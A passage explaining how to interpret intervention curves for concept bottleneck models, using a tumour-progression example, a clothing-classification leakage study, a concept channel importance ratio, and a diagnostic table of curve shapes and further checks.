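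The researchers attribute the lower score to contradictions among partly corrected concepts, which can make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose a tumour grew from 10 to 15 cubic centimetres, a 50% increase that exceeds the 40% threshold for progression. The model estimates 6 and 9, so both volumes are wrong but the increase is still 50%. If a doctor corrects only the first volume to 10, the tumour appears to have shrunk by 10%, and the volume rule indicates stable disease. Correcting the second volume as well restores the right answer.

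Here the two errors cancel in the arithmetic of a clinical rule, so correcting only one leaves the other uncancelled. Nothing has leaked, unlike in the knee example. The score falls because the prediction depends on the concepts, so a tester would be wrong to conclude from the fall that the model ignores them.

The training was supposed to prevent this kind of failure. It randomly replaced predicted measurements with true ones and penalized differences between the model's answers with and without the replacements. Removing the penalty cut the uncorrected score from 0.696 to 0.354 in one of five test splits, so the penalty did help the model learn. But it also discourages the model from changing its answer after a correction, and it would be zero for a model that ignored its concepts.

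The concepts do not fully determine the diagnosis, so correcting all of them would not guarantee the right category. A simple program that applied the clinical thresholds to the true concept values scored only 0.346. The researchers suggest that the doctors who labelled the scans also considered steroid use, clinical decline and disease that the measurements miss. The exact scores are uncertain because the rarer categories have so few patients, but the gap between random and ordered corrections appeared in all five test splits.

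### Reading an intervention curve

The shape of an intervention curve narrows down the explanations, but a tester usually needs another measurement to choose between them. For a plain model, a useful measurement is the accuracy of a label predictor trained and tested on true concept values alone. Kalampalikis and colleagues used this on small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". The concepts cannot separate all the classes, so the true values allow an accuracy of only 60%. A plain bottleneck still reached about 91% before any correction, and fell to about 60% as they corrected its concepts.

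The starting accuracy shows that the model used information beyond the true concepts, because a plain model without leakage could exceed 60% only by chance. The fall in accuracy shows that this extra information was in the values that the corrections replaced. The model depended heavily on those values, but not only on their yes-or-no meaning. If accuracy had ended well below 60%, leakage alone could not have explained it. The label predictor would also have had to use the values in a way that didn't match their meaning in the labels.

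For a hybrid model, accuracy above that level is not a warning sign, since the unlabelled channels exist to provide it. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead measure how much the prediction owes to each source:

concept channel importance = contribution of the concepts ÷ (contribution of the concepts + contribution of the unlabelled channels)

Each source's contribution is the average of how much it reduces the loss by itself and how much further it reduces the loss when added to the other source. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 1.2, the unlabelled channels alone by 0.8, and both together by 1.6. The concepts contribute (1.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 1.0 and the channels contribute (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.6, so concept channel importance is 1.0 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.63.

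Randomly switching off the unlabelled channels more often during training raised this ratio and made corrections help more. A flat curve with a ratio near 0 therefore suggests that the model ignores its concepts. If the curve is flat but the ratio is high, the tester should first look for a shortage of errors or a problem with the edit. The ratio cannot detect leakage within the concept values, because it attributes all the information in those values to the concepts.

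The table combines these measurements with the wrong-value edits and control edits that testers can run on ordinary data.

| Curve | Possible explanations | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | The encoder made few errors | Count how many concept values the corrections changed, and try wrong-value edits |
| | The label predictor ignores the concepts, or a bypass outweighs them | Measure concept channel importance, and edit concepts while keeping the bypass from a clean input |
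| | The concepts have little to do with the label | Train a label predictor on the true concept values alone |
| Rising | The label predictor uses the concepts as named | Shuffle the labels among the concepts: the gain should disappear |
| | The model learned to respond to this kind of edit | Insert values that the encoder produced for other inputs |
| | The concept labels give away the class | Use labels that describe the individual input |
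| Falling | Corrections erase leaked information | See whether accuracy falls from above the level that true concepts allow and ends near it |
| | The label predictor had adapted to the encoder's errors | Retrain only the label predictor with random corrections and repeat the test |
| | The concept labels are wrong, or the inserted numbers are unsuitable | Check a sample of labels by hand, and insert the model's own rounded answers |
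| Uneven | Partly corrected concepts contradict one another | Correct related concepts together |
| | Errors that had cancelled out no longer do | Compare each correction made alone with the same corrections made in pairs |
| | The test set is small, or one order was unlucky | Repeat with other orders, test samples and training runs |
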